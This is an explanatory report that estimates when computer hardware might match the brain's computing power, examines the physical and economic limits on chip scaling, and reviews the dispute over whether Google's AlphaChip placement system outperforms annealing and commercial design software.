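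- **$2.6 million, 10²¹.** At the same price, $2.6 million buys 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The gap is a factor of about 7,500, or 12.9 doublings. At 1.7 years each they take 21.9 years from the end of 2025, which gives 2047.
- **20 watts, 10¹⁵.** Colossus 2 performs about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Its computing equipment draws about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A 20-watt share of the machine performs 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The gap is a factor of 32, or five doublings, which at two years each gives 2036.
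- **Largest data centre, 10²¹.** One and a half million H100s at 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s make 1.5 × 10²¹. The gap is a factor of 0.67, or −0.57 doublings. At seven months each, the site record passed 10²¹ about four months before November 2026.

The last result is the least certain of the cells counted as passed. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent as a unit of peak performance, and newer chips gain more over the H100 at 4 bits than at 16, so the true 16-bit speed of Colossus 2 could be close to 10²¹.

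Every speed in the table is also a theoretical peak. Pilz and colleagues assume that large training runs achieve 40% of that peak. Using the same figure here would add 1.3 doublings to each gap, or two to four years for most machines, and would put Colossus 2 back below 10²¹.

Peak speed can also understate a machine's usefulness. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but runs some trained models about as well because its memory is fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that includes memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold. A brain-like program would probably depend on memory in the same way, so a FLOP/s trend may miss some of the progress.

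The dates in the 20-watt row depend on what the 20 watts have to power. A B200 performs 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and draws about 1,000 watts. If we count only the chip's own power, 20 watts supported 4.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2024, and the date for 10¹⁵ moves from 2036 to 2033. Counting the whole machine's power seems fairer, since a brain's 20 watts also power its memory and communication. The dates for 10²¹ are only extrapolations of the trend. If every 16-bit operation erased 16 bits, Landauer's limit would require about twice the 20 watts for 10²¹ operations a second.

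### Which choices give 2045?

A single accelerator, the largest data centre and the hardware a person's wages can pay for all passed Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 2023. The other two machines should reach it between 2033 and 2040, at least five years before 2045. Someone who expects hardware to match the brain only in 2045 must therefore believe that the brain does much more computing than Carlsmith estimates, or that the trends will slow sharply.

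At the faster rates, two dates in the table fall close to 2045. $2.6 million of hardware reaches 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2047, and $1,000 of hardware reaches 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2044. Neither date is robust, because the slower price trend moves them to 2058 and 2053. Dates far beyond 2045 come mostly from requiring 10²¹ FLOP/s from a small machine. They matter only if each neuron needs something like the deep network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained, and if people insist on running the result on one chip, on $1,000 of hardware or on 20 watts.

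The $1,000 cell also corresponds to one of Kurzweil's milestones, the point at which a year's new hardware would equal all human brains combined. He expected it in the early 2030s, but at 16 bits and the recent doubling time it comes in 2044. His 2045 milestone is a billion times higher. Reaching it would take another 30 doublings, or 51 years, which moves it to about 2095.

Buyers could reach the first of these milestones sooner by spending more. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $196 billion of AI chips sold in 2025, with the computing power of roughly 16 million H100s, or 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s. Kurzweil's total for humanity, 10²⁶, is about 6,500 times as much. The computing power sold each quarter is doubling every nine months, and at that rate a year's sales would match Kurzweil's total in about 2035. But computing power per dollar is growing much more slowly, so spending would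 have to rise to about $27 trillion a year.

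## Can the hardware trends continue until 2045?

Conventional chips can probably keep improving long enough to meet most of the crossing dates in the 2030s. Meeting many of the later dates would require more efficiency or more transistors than present technology is likely to provide, and Kurzweil's milestone for 2045 is far beyond what that technology could achieve.

### Why smaller transistors stopped running cooler

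Until the mid-2000s, engineers could shrink transistors without making chips hotter, a pattern called Dennard scaling. Switching a transistor means charging it and its wires, which takes energy proportional to their capacitance and to the square of the voltage. If every dimension shrinks by a factor of 1.4, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and each can switch 1.4 times as often. Capacitance falls by the same factor, and if the voltage does too, each switch takes 2.8 times less energy. These changes cancel out (2 × 1.4 ÷ 2.8 = 1), so the chip runs faster on the same power per square millimetre.

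The supply voltage then stopped falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and at room temperature its gate voltage must drop by at least 60 millivolts to cut that current tenfold. *Beyond Transistor Scaling* (King Liu, 2009) explains that leakage kept engineers from lowering the supply voltage in proportion to the transistor's size. At a fixed voltage, the same 1.4-fold shrink doubles the power per square millimetre. According to *Prospects for Computing Beyond CMOS*, the old scaling rules failed at the 90-nanometre generation, and clock speeds stopped rising as a result. Operating voltages have still not dropped below 0.7 volts, according to *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* (Tom's Hardware).

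New transistor shapes have since removed most of the leakage. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that the 80 billion transistors of an Nvidia H100 would leak 520 watts if they were the older flat type. (CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips.) With transistors shaped like fins, which the gate surrounds on three sides, the leakage is about a hundredth of a watt. But the 60-millivolt rule still applies, and one analysis the paper cites finds that a practical circuit needs at least 0.5 volts.

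### How much smaller can transistors get?

The Belgian research organisation imec publishes a roadmap that chipmakers use to plan future generations. The names of these generations, such as "2 nanometre", no longer describe the size of anything on the chip. Two real dimensions matter more. The gate pitch is the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, and the cell height is the height of the standard blocks from which engineers build circuits. Multiplying them gives a rough measure of the area that a piece of logic takes up. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives these figures, from which the last column follows:

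| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Logic density, N2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 | 132 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 42 | 98 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

Density rises 3.2-fold in 12 years, or one doubling every seven years. The gate pitch shrinks by only a fifth, so most of the gain comes from shorter cells, which from about 2033 depend on stacking one transistor of each pair on top of the other. An older industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite forecasts no faster progress, with a gate pitch of 38 nanometres in 2037.

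The schedule has also slipped. An earlier imec roadmap put the 0.2-nanometre generation in 2039, according to PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10 nm silicon won't arrive until*. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) describes a newer version that puts it around 2041. That generation may need new materials. According to imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap*, silicon channels thinner than 10 nanometres carry much less current, so imec is studying semiconductors that form sheets a few atoms thick.

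The roadmap is slow because wires, contacts and leakage are hard to reduce along with the transistor. The size of atoms is a more distant limit. Each transistor on an H100 takes up about 10,000 square nanometres, the area of a square 100 nanometres wide, while Ho and colleagues estimate that the narrowest workable transistor would be 2.5 to 15 nanometres wide.

At imec's pace, the transistor count of a single die would grow from Rubin's 168 billion to about 1.1 trillion by 2045 and would not reach 10¹⁴, the low estimate for the number of synapses in the brain, until about 2090. The dates of 2044 to 2054 from the transistor trends therefore look much too early for a single die.

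### Larger packages and stacked chips

Manufacturers can also put more silicon in each package by joining several dies. Lithography machines, which print the circuits with light, limit each die to about 800 square millimetres, the area one exposure covers. ASML, the Dutch company that makes these machines, has begun shipping a "High-NA" model that prints finer details but may lower that limit. According to Always Be Curious, the new optics shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other, whereas earlier machines shrink it fourfold in both. If the masks stay the same size, one exposure covers only about 400 square millimetres. A large processor would then need more dies, or chipmakers would have to join two exposures precisely.

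Stacking dies adds transistors without making the package wider. Liu and Wong see no reason why the density of vertical connections cannot grow at least tenfold, and they report 12-layer test stacks of memory that are 0.6 millimetres thick. Memory, however, produces much less heat than a processor. An H100 draws 700 watts, so a stack of ten such dies would produce 7,000 watts, and nearly all of that heat would have to leave through the surface of a single die. Tom's Hardware notes that stacking also raises the resistance to heat flow and makes local hot spots worse. In *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, a January 2026 slide deck from Stanford University, the computer scientist John Hennessy lists cooling, the density of connections, and reliability and yield as the challenges for dense stacks.

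Stacking can reduce the heat from each operation, though, because it shortens the wires. According to Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), but moving one bit across the chip takes 600. Moving a 16-bit number that far uses about 64 times as much energy as calculating with it, and moving it off the chip uses even more. A stack is worth building if the energy saved by shorter wires outweighs the difficulty of cooling the middle layers.

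This favours stacks with only one or two layers of fast logic. AMD's MI300A already places nine computing dies on four base dies that hold fast memory and handle data traffic. Imec plans to extend this idea in the 2030s by using the most advanced transistors only for dense logic and putting memory, power supply and communication on other layers. But matching the brain's number of connections with 10¹⁴ transistors would still take about 90 full-size dies, even at the density that imec's trend implies for 2045.

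### How efficient can conventional chips become?

The 20-watt crossing dates depend on efficiency, and here Ho and colleagues give the most explicit estimate. They add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Here N is the number of transistors that switch, and they assume one wire for each.

| Input | Range for the best possible chip |
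|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| N, switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| C, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| L, average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The range for Q is 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, because a switch that used only the minimum would flip at random too often. At the geometric midpoint of each range, the wires use about as much energy as the transistors.

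Sampling all the inputs gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule for the limit. Ho and colleagues assume that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so the 16-bit limit is a sixteenth of that, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. Their uncertainty is about a factor of five in either direction, so the possible improvement ranges from roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2 to 2.7 years, chips will reach the central estimate between about 2037 and 2043.

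Even then, a 16-bit operation would use about 75,000 times the thermodynamic minimum for erasing 16 bits. A multiplier has to switch many transistors for each result, each transistor needs extra energy to switch reliably, and charging the wires takes energy too.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) puts conventional chips only about a factor of ten from their ultimate limit. This differs from Ho and colleagues' estimate partly because Sandia's figure concerns the energy of the basic devices, while Ho and colleagues also count savings from circuits that use fewer transistors for each operation. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs perhaps 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves that arithmetic, designers could gain about a factor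 of ten.

Both limits apply to chips that turn the energy of each switch into heat. "Adiabatic" circuits charge and discharge gradually so that they can recover most of the energy, and Sandia National Laboratories expects them to be more than 100 times as efficient. But *Prospects for Computing Beyond CMOS* reports that careful studies in the 1990s found that adiabatic circuits built from CMOS transistors had no advantage over ordinary low-power circuits. A crossing date that assumes adiabatic circuits therefore depends on unproven technology.

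### What fabs, tools and electricity cost

A trend can also end because nobody will pay for the next step, which Imec calls the "cost wall". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the price of one of ASML's advanced lithography machines at about $200 million and its High-NA successor at about $400 million. A large fab might have ten, which would cost $2 billion to $4 billion before the building and other equipment. In 2021 TSMC planned to spend $100 billion on new fabs over three years.

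Each process generation used to make transistors cheaper, but this may have stopped. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compared the prices of Nvidia's eight-GPU servers and found that a dollar bought 0.9 million transistors in the 2017 model, 1.9 million in the 2020 model and 1.8 million in the 2023 model. These prices include Nvidia's profit, so they are an imperfect guide to manufacturing cost. New process generations now arrive every three years, with smaller yearly refinements in between.

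Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculate that a $30,000 H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. But if chips became ten times cheaper without becoming more efficient, the electricity would cost as much as the chip. After that, cheaper chips could not make computing much cheaper unless efficiency improved too.

For the largest machines, the supply of power matters more than its price. The power use of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every year, and Colossus 2's computing equipment draws about 946 megawatts. At that rate, the largest machine would need 30 gigawatts by about 2031, as much as California generates, and 500 gigawatts by about 2035, as much as the United States generates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that 100 gigawatts of new power plants could easily cost $1 trillion. The growth of the largest machines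 must therefore slow long before 2045.

### The case of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make the most detailed argument that hardware will hold AI back until after 2043. Sanders studied possible successors to the silicon transistor for his doctorate and worked at OpenAI when they wrote the essay. They multiply the probabilities of ten steps that AI must pass to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Two of the steps concern hardware, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

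- The computing for one human-equivalent AI falls below $25 an hour: 16%.
- The industry builds enough chips and power plants: 46%.

For the cost step, they estimate the brain's computation at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. They assume that an H100 costs $2.50 an hour and does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so matching the brain would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. That cost has to fall by a factor of about 100,000. Computing per dollar had been improving by about 27% a year, which would give a 38-fold gain in 15 years. They therefore put the chance of at least a tenfold improvement at 98%, a hundredfold at 48% and a thousandfold at 8%. They are much less sure how much computing an AI would need, so they give equal weight to ten levels, from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less to 10²⁵ or more. Combining the two distributions gives the 16%.

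The result depends far more on the brain estimate than on the hardware forecast. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, as Carlsmith thinks likely, the H100 of 2023 already meets the target at $2.50 an hour. If the brain requires 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a tenfold improvement in hardware would bring the cost to $25 an hour, and "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" considers that improvement nearly certain. The paper reaches its higher estimate by counting each neuron's computation 100 times a second and treating the neuron as a deep network like that of Beniaguev and colleagues, which gives only an upper bound.

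The production step has the same weakness. They imagine a chip 100 times better than the H100 and ask how many silicon wafers it would take to make enough of these chips for training and for a tenth of the world's work. Their answers range from tens of thousands of wafers to a billion. They put the odds of making enough at 99% for the lowest demand and 2% for the highest, with an average of 51%. The need for power plants lowers the probability for this step to 46%.

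Their claim that nothing will replace the transistor in time is stronger. Six major improvements to chipmaking took between 12 and 40 years to go from first prototype to mass production, so a successor that matters by 2043 should already exist in a laboratory. They cite IEEE Spectrum (2022), which collected seven experts' predictions for the transistor of 2047. Sri Samavedam of imec agreed that the designs of 2047 already exist at laboratory scale, but Sayeef Salahuddin of Berkeley disagreed. Experts expected transistors to remain the main computing element, probably stacked and made with new materials. Richard Schultz of AMD expected designers to concentrate on lowering power and reducing the need for advanced cooling.

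King Liu, also at Berkeley, made the boldest prediction, 10 trillion transistors per square centimetre. A full-size die would then hold about 8 × 10¹³, close to the brain's synapse count. In a single layer, each transistor would have only 10 square nanometres, a thousandth of the space available to each one on an H100. Imec's roadmap doesn't come close to that density, so the prediction makes sense only with a great many layers.

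Events since 2023 have supported parts of their case. TSMC had forecast density gains of 30% and then a little over 10% for its next two generations, after gains of more than 70% in earlier ones, and imec's 2026 roadmap also shows slow progress. But production has grown much faster than they expected. They described a 50% annual rise in Nvidia's data-centre revenue, then about $16 billion a year, as "blistering". World sales of AI chips reached about $196 billion in 2025. That total includes other makers, but it is several times what Nvidia's revenue would have been with 50% annual growth. Computing per dollar has also risen faster than the 27% a year they extrapolated, largely because of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

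Lithography has also advanced. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quoted ASML's technology chief, who suspected in 2022 that High-NA would be the last big step in the optics, but by 2024 ASML had added a further step, "Hyper-NA", to its roadmap. ASML's newest standard machine processes 230 wafers an hour, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed 160.

### How performance kept rising

Chips have kept improving because engineers found other sources of speed when the old ones ran out. Shrinking the transistors provided only part of the roughly threefold gain from Nvidia's A100 to the H100. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, transistor density rose by 50%, clock speed by 40% and operations per transistor in each cycle by 50%.

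The same is true of Google's accelerators over a longer period. According to Hennessy's slides, peak speed on 16-bit numbers rose from 46 trillion operations a second in the second-generation TPU (2017) to 2,300 trillion in the seventh. The number of chips that Google links into one "pod" rose from 256 to 9,216. A pod's peak speed therefore rose about 1,800-fold, of which a factor of 36 came from using more chips.

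Liu and Wong expect better materials, packaging and circuit design to keep hardware improving. They report that a combined measure of speed and energy efficiency has tripled every two years for 15 years. Efficiency alone has grown more slowly, because the measure also includes gains in speed.

Several of these sources can run out too. Specialised chips gained a lot by dropping most of a general-purpose processor's control circuits, which took up 30% of one Intel core but only 2% of the second TPU, and designers can't repeat that saving. Number formats can't shrink much below 4 bits. Memory speed per chip rose only 12-fold from the second TPU to the seventh, while arithmetic sped up 50-fold. Hennessy describes the "easy gains" from specialised chips as "largely harvested".

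Adding more circuits side by side also has a limit. A circuit that runs at a lower voltage is slower but uses less energy, so designers can save power by running many slow cores instead of one fast one. King Liu points out that this works only until each core reaches its lowest energy per operation. Below that voltage, leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves, and any further gain in performance takes more power.

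### Which crossing dates are at risk

Ho and colleagues' central estimate can be used to check the dates against the power each machine would need. The next table assumes 16-bit numbers and counts only the power used by the chips.

| Speed (FLOP/s) | Power at the efficiency of Nvidia's B200 | Power at the estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 450 watts | 3.4 watts |
| 10¹⁷ | 45 kilowatts | 340 watts |
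| 10²¹ | 450 megawatts | 3.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 45 terawatts | 340 gigawatts |

The forecast dates in the 2030s remain plausible. Twenty watts can support 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with a margin of about six times, although memory, cooling and networks would use up some of that margin. A single accelerator with 10¹⁷ FLOP/s could run on 5 kilowatts if efficiency rose ninefold, which would take until about 2030 to 2033 at recent rates. The forecast date of 2033 to 2037 for such an accelerator is therefore plausible if engineers can cool a 5-kilowatt package.

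Cost is the greater obstacle to the $1,000 machine. To reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it would need about 45 times the H100's computing per dollar, which is within what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect for 2043. To reach 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it would need about 4,500 times as much, and they give even a thousandfold gain only an 8% chance. The forecast of 2044 to 2053 is physically possible but probably too early.

The estimated limit on energy efficiency rules out most of the later dates. Running 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on 20 watts would require 17 times the maximum efficiency at 16 bits, and slightly more than the maximum at 4 bits. At the 16-bit limit, one accelerator with 10²¹ FLOP/s would draw 3.4 megawatts. If $2.6 million of hardware ran at that speed, it would use about $340 of electricity an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, more than three times the $100 hourly wage that AI Impacts used to set the budget. These conclusions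 could change if the true limit is several times higher than Ho and colleagues' central estimate, or if adiabatic circuits work.

Kurzweil's 2045 milestone would remain out of reach even then. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, but a computer that fast would use 340 gigawatts at the estimated limit, about two-thirds of the electricity the United States generates. A year's production of such machines would perform 10³⁵ calculations a second and need more than a thousand times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

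## How does AI arrange the parts of a chip, and does it beat other tools?

The best-known AI system for chip layout is Google's AlphaChip, which decides where the large blocks of a circuit go. Google uses AlphaChip's layouts in its AI accelerators and reports that they are better than its engineers' layouts. But in the most thorough outside test, a commercial program took minutes to produce layouts with shorter wires than those AlphaChip produced in days. The choice of tool changed the power use of the finished designs by less than a tenth.

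### The steps of chip design

Engineers take a chip through roughly nine steps before a fab can make it:

1. Specification: the company decides what the chip must do, how much power it may use and what it may cost.
2. Architecture: engineers choose the processors, memories and links that will meet those targets.
3. RTL: engineers write register-transfer-level code, which describes what the circuits do in each clock cycle.
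4. Verification: engineers simulate the code and look for cases where it departs from the specification. This work overlaps with the writing of the RTL.
5. Synthesis: software translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and memory blocks with the connections between them.
6. Placement: engineers and software decide where each part sits on the chip.
7. Routing: software lays out the clock and power lines and finds a path for every wire.
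8. Final checks: software tests whether signals arrive on time and whether the layout obeys the fab's rules, and engineers fix what fails.
9. Tape-out: the company sends the finished design to the fab.

Companies seldom publish how long each step takes. As a rough guide, a large chip needs some months for its architecture, often more than a year for RTL and verification together, and several months from synthesis to tape-out. OpenAI says it took its Jalapeño chip from initial design to tape-out in nine months with help from AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*.

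Electronic design automation (EDA) software already does the synthesis and routing, and much of the placement and checking. Engineers still set its targets, study the results and rerun it. People do most of the work in the first four steps, although language models have begun to write and check RTL.

AlphaChip places a netlist's macros, which are large ready-made components such as memories. It leaves the final placement of the standard cells, which are small logic gates, to ordinary EDA software. A block of a chip may have millions of standard cells but typically has fewer than 1,000 macros, according to the survey *Towards Machine Learning for Placement and Routing in Chip Design* (2022). The positions of the macros largely determine where everything else can go.

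### How AlphaChip works

AlphaChip learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries many layouts and adjusts itself to get better scores. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described the method a year before Google published it in the journal Nature. It treats placement as a game with one move per macro:

1. Software groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and represents the netlist as a graph. Each macro or cluster is a node, and each connection is an edge.
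2. A neural network turns the graph into numbers that describe each node and its connections.
3. The program divides the chip's surface into a grid, on average about 30 rows by 30 columns, and sorts the macros from largest to smallest.
4. A second network gives each available grid cell a probability, and the program puts the next macro in one of them. It rules out cells that are already too full.
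5. After the last macro, a simpler program places the clusters. It treats connections as springs that pull parts together and adds a force that pushes overlapping parts away from each other.
6. The program scores the layout, adjusts the networks to make high-scoring moves more likely, and starts again.

Trying every layout would be impossible because a design with 133 macros on a grid of 900 cells has about 10³⁹³ arrangements, including those in which macros overlap.

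The score has to be quick to calculate. The program needs hundreds of thousands of examples to learn from, and commercial software can take more than a day to evaluate a single layout. AlphaChip therefore uses a rough substitute, the proxy cost. With the weights that outside researchers used on the advice of Google engineers, the formula is

proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

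To estimate wire length, the program draws the smallest rectangle around each set of connected parts and adds its width to its height. If three connected parts sit at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7. The program adds up these estimates for all the sets and rescales the total. Density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and congestion measures how many wires need the same space. The 2020 version treated density as a fixed limit instead of a term in the score.

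The program receives its reward, the negative of this cost, only after placing the last macro. It isn't told directly which move made a layout bad, so it needs many attempts to learn. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists this low sample efficiency among AlphaChip's weaknesses.

Google's remedy is pre-training. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip trains on blocks from earlier TPUs, such as memory controllers, before it lays out the blocks of a new one. For the Nature paper, Google pre-trained it on 20 blocks for 48 hours. On Ariane, an open-source processor, the pre-trained AlphaChip took 6 hours to produce a layout that a version without pre-training nearly matched after 48 hours.

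### What Google reports

The 2020 paper claimed that AlphaChip could match or beat human experts in under six hours, whereas the best existing methods took several weeks per block and needed expert guidance. Google then used AlphaChip in production. It placed 10 blocks in the TPU v5e, with 3.2% less wire than human experts' layouts, according to The Decoder. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, report 15 blocks in the TPU v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation, with a wider margin over the experts each time. Google also used seven AlphaChip layouts in its Axion processor. Marini (2025), in *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*, reports that Google used AlphaChip for the seventh-generation TPU as well.

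Google's strongest evidence that AlphaChip beats rival software is a May 2020 study of 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked layouts without knowing which method had made them, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Goldie and colleagues do not name the programs because standard licences forbid customers from publishing such comparisons.

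Outsiders cannot repeat this study because Google keeps its TPU designs secret. Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results showing AlphaChip's performance, but neither provided any.

### The case against AlphaChip

The best-known critic is Igor Markov, a specialist in chip placement. He published his critique as a preprint, *The False Dawn* (2023), and then in a journal as *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He compared the Nature paper with two later studies and did no new experiments. One study was by other researchers at Google, and the other was *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego.

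Both studies found that AlphaChip usually lost to simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Annealing starts with any layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that improves the layout's score and, early on, some that worsen it, so that it does not get stuck in a mediocre layout. It gradually accepts fewer of the changes that worsen the score.

Markov gives several reasons why AlphaChip might do worse. It places macros one by one, whereas annealing can go back and move any of them. Its coarse grid spreads small macros apart. On one public test circuit, the total wire length was 44.1 units with AlphaChip and 27.5 with RePlAce, an academic program not restricted to such a grid. The proxy cost ignores timing (how late the slowest signals arrive), although the Nature paper claimed better timing. The six-hour figure also excludes pre-training.

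Markov also alleges that the paper misreports its results. Nature investigated, and in September 2024 it removed a warning it had attached to the paper and published an addendum by the paper's authors. Goldie and colleagues say this clears them, while Markov says the addendum answers none of his main points.

Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. He also co-wrote the critical Google study, which an internal Google committee had refused to release because it found the conclusions unsupported. Andrew Kahng, senior author on the San Diego study, helped write RePlAce, one of the programs that Google claimed to have beaten. The experiments matter more than the accusations, and the San Diego team has published most of its data and code.

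### Pre-training and computing power

Goldie and colleagues reply that the San Diego team tested a weakened version of AlphaChip. They say the team skipped pre-training, and compare this to judging the Go program AlphaGo after removing everything it had learned from earlier games. They also say the team used far less computing power, stopped training too early and used chip designs for outdated manufacturing processes.

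The team gave two reasons for skipping pre-training. Google had not yet released a pre-trained model, and Google had written in its instructions that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the published ones. But the objections were reasonable, and the team ran the tests again. In December 2025, a journal accepted the new study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues.

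| | Google, 2021 | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | none | Google's released model, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks |
| Processes generating practice layouts | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Process technology | below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

The team kept eight GPUs because an earlier Google paper had recommended this, and it doubled the recommended training length. To check that it was running AlphaChip properly, it used the one test case Google has published, a 7-nanometre version of Ariane. AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 from Google's own runs.

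The main tests used three open-source designs, each in three process technologies. The next table compares the total length of each method's finished wiring with the pre-trained AlphaChip's. A negative number means the other method needed less wire.

| Design | Process | Simulated annealing | Cadence's program | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 133 macros | 45 nm | −20% | −19% | −6% |
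| | 12 nm | −11% | −16% | +4% |
| | 7 nm | −13% | −17% | +16% |
| BlackParrot, 220 macros | 45 nm | −13% | −30% | −22% |
| | 12 nm | −13% | −34% | −29% |
| | 7 nm | −18% | −31% | −27% |
| MemPool Group, 324 macros | 45 nm | +2% | −9% | −4% |
| | 12 nm | +2% | −14% | −7% |
| | 7 nm | −1% | −15% | −10% |

The program from Cadence, one of the main EDA companies, beat AlphaChip in all nine cases. Annealing and the human experts each beat it in seven. The experts took less than 12 hours per design, so doing the job by hand does not always take the "several weeks" in Google's comparison.

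AlphaChip also used much more computing. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot it ran for 64 hours and used about 21,500 processor-hours, counting one GPU as ten processors. Annealing used about 900 and Cadence's program fewer than 3. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36.

Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training improves AlphaChip's results. On the same design, it cut wiring by 31% compared with training from scratch. It also let AlphaChip finish a larger design made of four copies of Google's Ariane test case (532 macros in total), on which training from scratch failed. But even with pre-training, AlphaChip needed 189 hours for the larger design, while Cadence's program took about five minutes and produced an estimated wire length 22% shorter.

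They had also objected that the commercial program was newer than AlphaChip, so the team tried the 2019 version on the 7-nanometre Ariane. That version still needed 13% less wire than AlphaChip.

The new tests support Google's position on another disputed point, whether AlphaChip depends on starting positions from commercial software. Markov had complained that it relied on them, which the Nature paper did not disclose, and the 2023 study found that they improved some results by up to 10%. But Goldie and colleagues removed the starting positions for one TPU block and saw no loss of quality, and the updated San Diego study found no benefit from them either.

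### Why a better score can mean a worse chip

AlphaChip's proxy cost is part of its problem. On Google's Ariane test case, the proxy cost of 0.761 consists of 0.092 for wire length, about 0.25 for density and 0.41 for congestion. Wire length is only an eighth of the total, so AlphaChip gains most by spreading parts out. Cadence's program scored 0.946 on the same test, which is much worse, but its estimated wire length was 21% shorter. In the main tests, routing software could still complete layouts that were congested according to the proxy cost.

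Cheng and colleagues also ranked 30 of AlphaChip's better layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane by proxy cost and compared this with their ranking on the finished design. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the rankings scored 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and at most 0.09 for timing. Goldie and colleagues had responded to a similar finding in the 2023 study by noting that language models also learn from an imperfect target, the next word in a text. The comparison with language models would be more persuasive if AlphaChip's finished layouts were better than its rivals'. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* favours learning the reward from experts' layouts instead, which might capture goals that a simple formula leaves out.

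The layouts differ less in power use and area, the measures that matter to a buyer, than they do in wiring. Layouts from Cadence's program used between 8% less and 2% more power than AlphaChip's, and the standard cells took up nearly the same area in both. Chip efficiency doubles about every two years, so an 8% power saving equals about three months of ordinary progress.

Speed varied more. The slowest signal limits a design's clock speed, and by that measure the human experts' layouts would run up to 12% faster than AlphaChip's. But timing results are noisy, so a single comparison is weak evidence. In nine runs of an untrained AlphaChip on one design, the slowest signal missed its deadline by 97 to 198 picoseconds.

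### Why Google might use it anyway

AlphaChip may still be useful to Google. Its released model was trained on TPU blocks, but the San Diego team tested it on general-purpose processors, where that training may help less. Nobody outside Google has tested it on a TPU block. Google's published gain of 3.2% is over its own engineers, and AlphaChip beat the human expert on two of the three Ariane designs. Both results are compatible with AlphaChip doing worse than Cadence's program.

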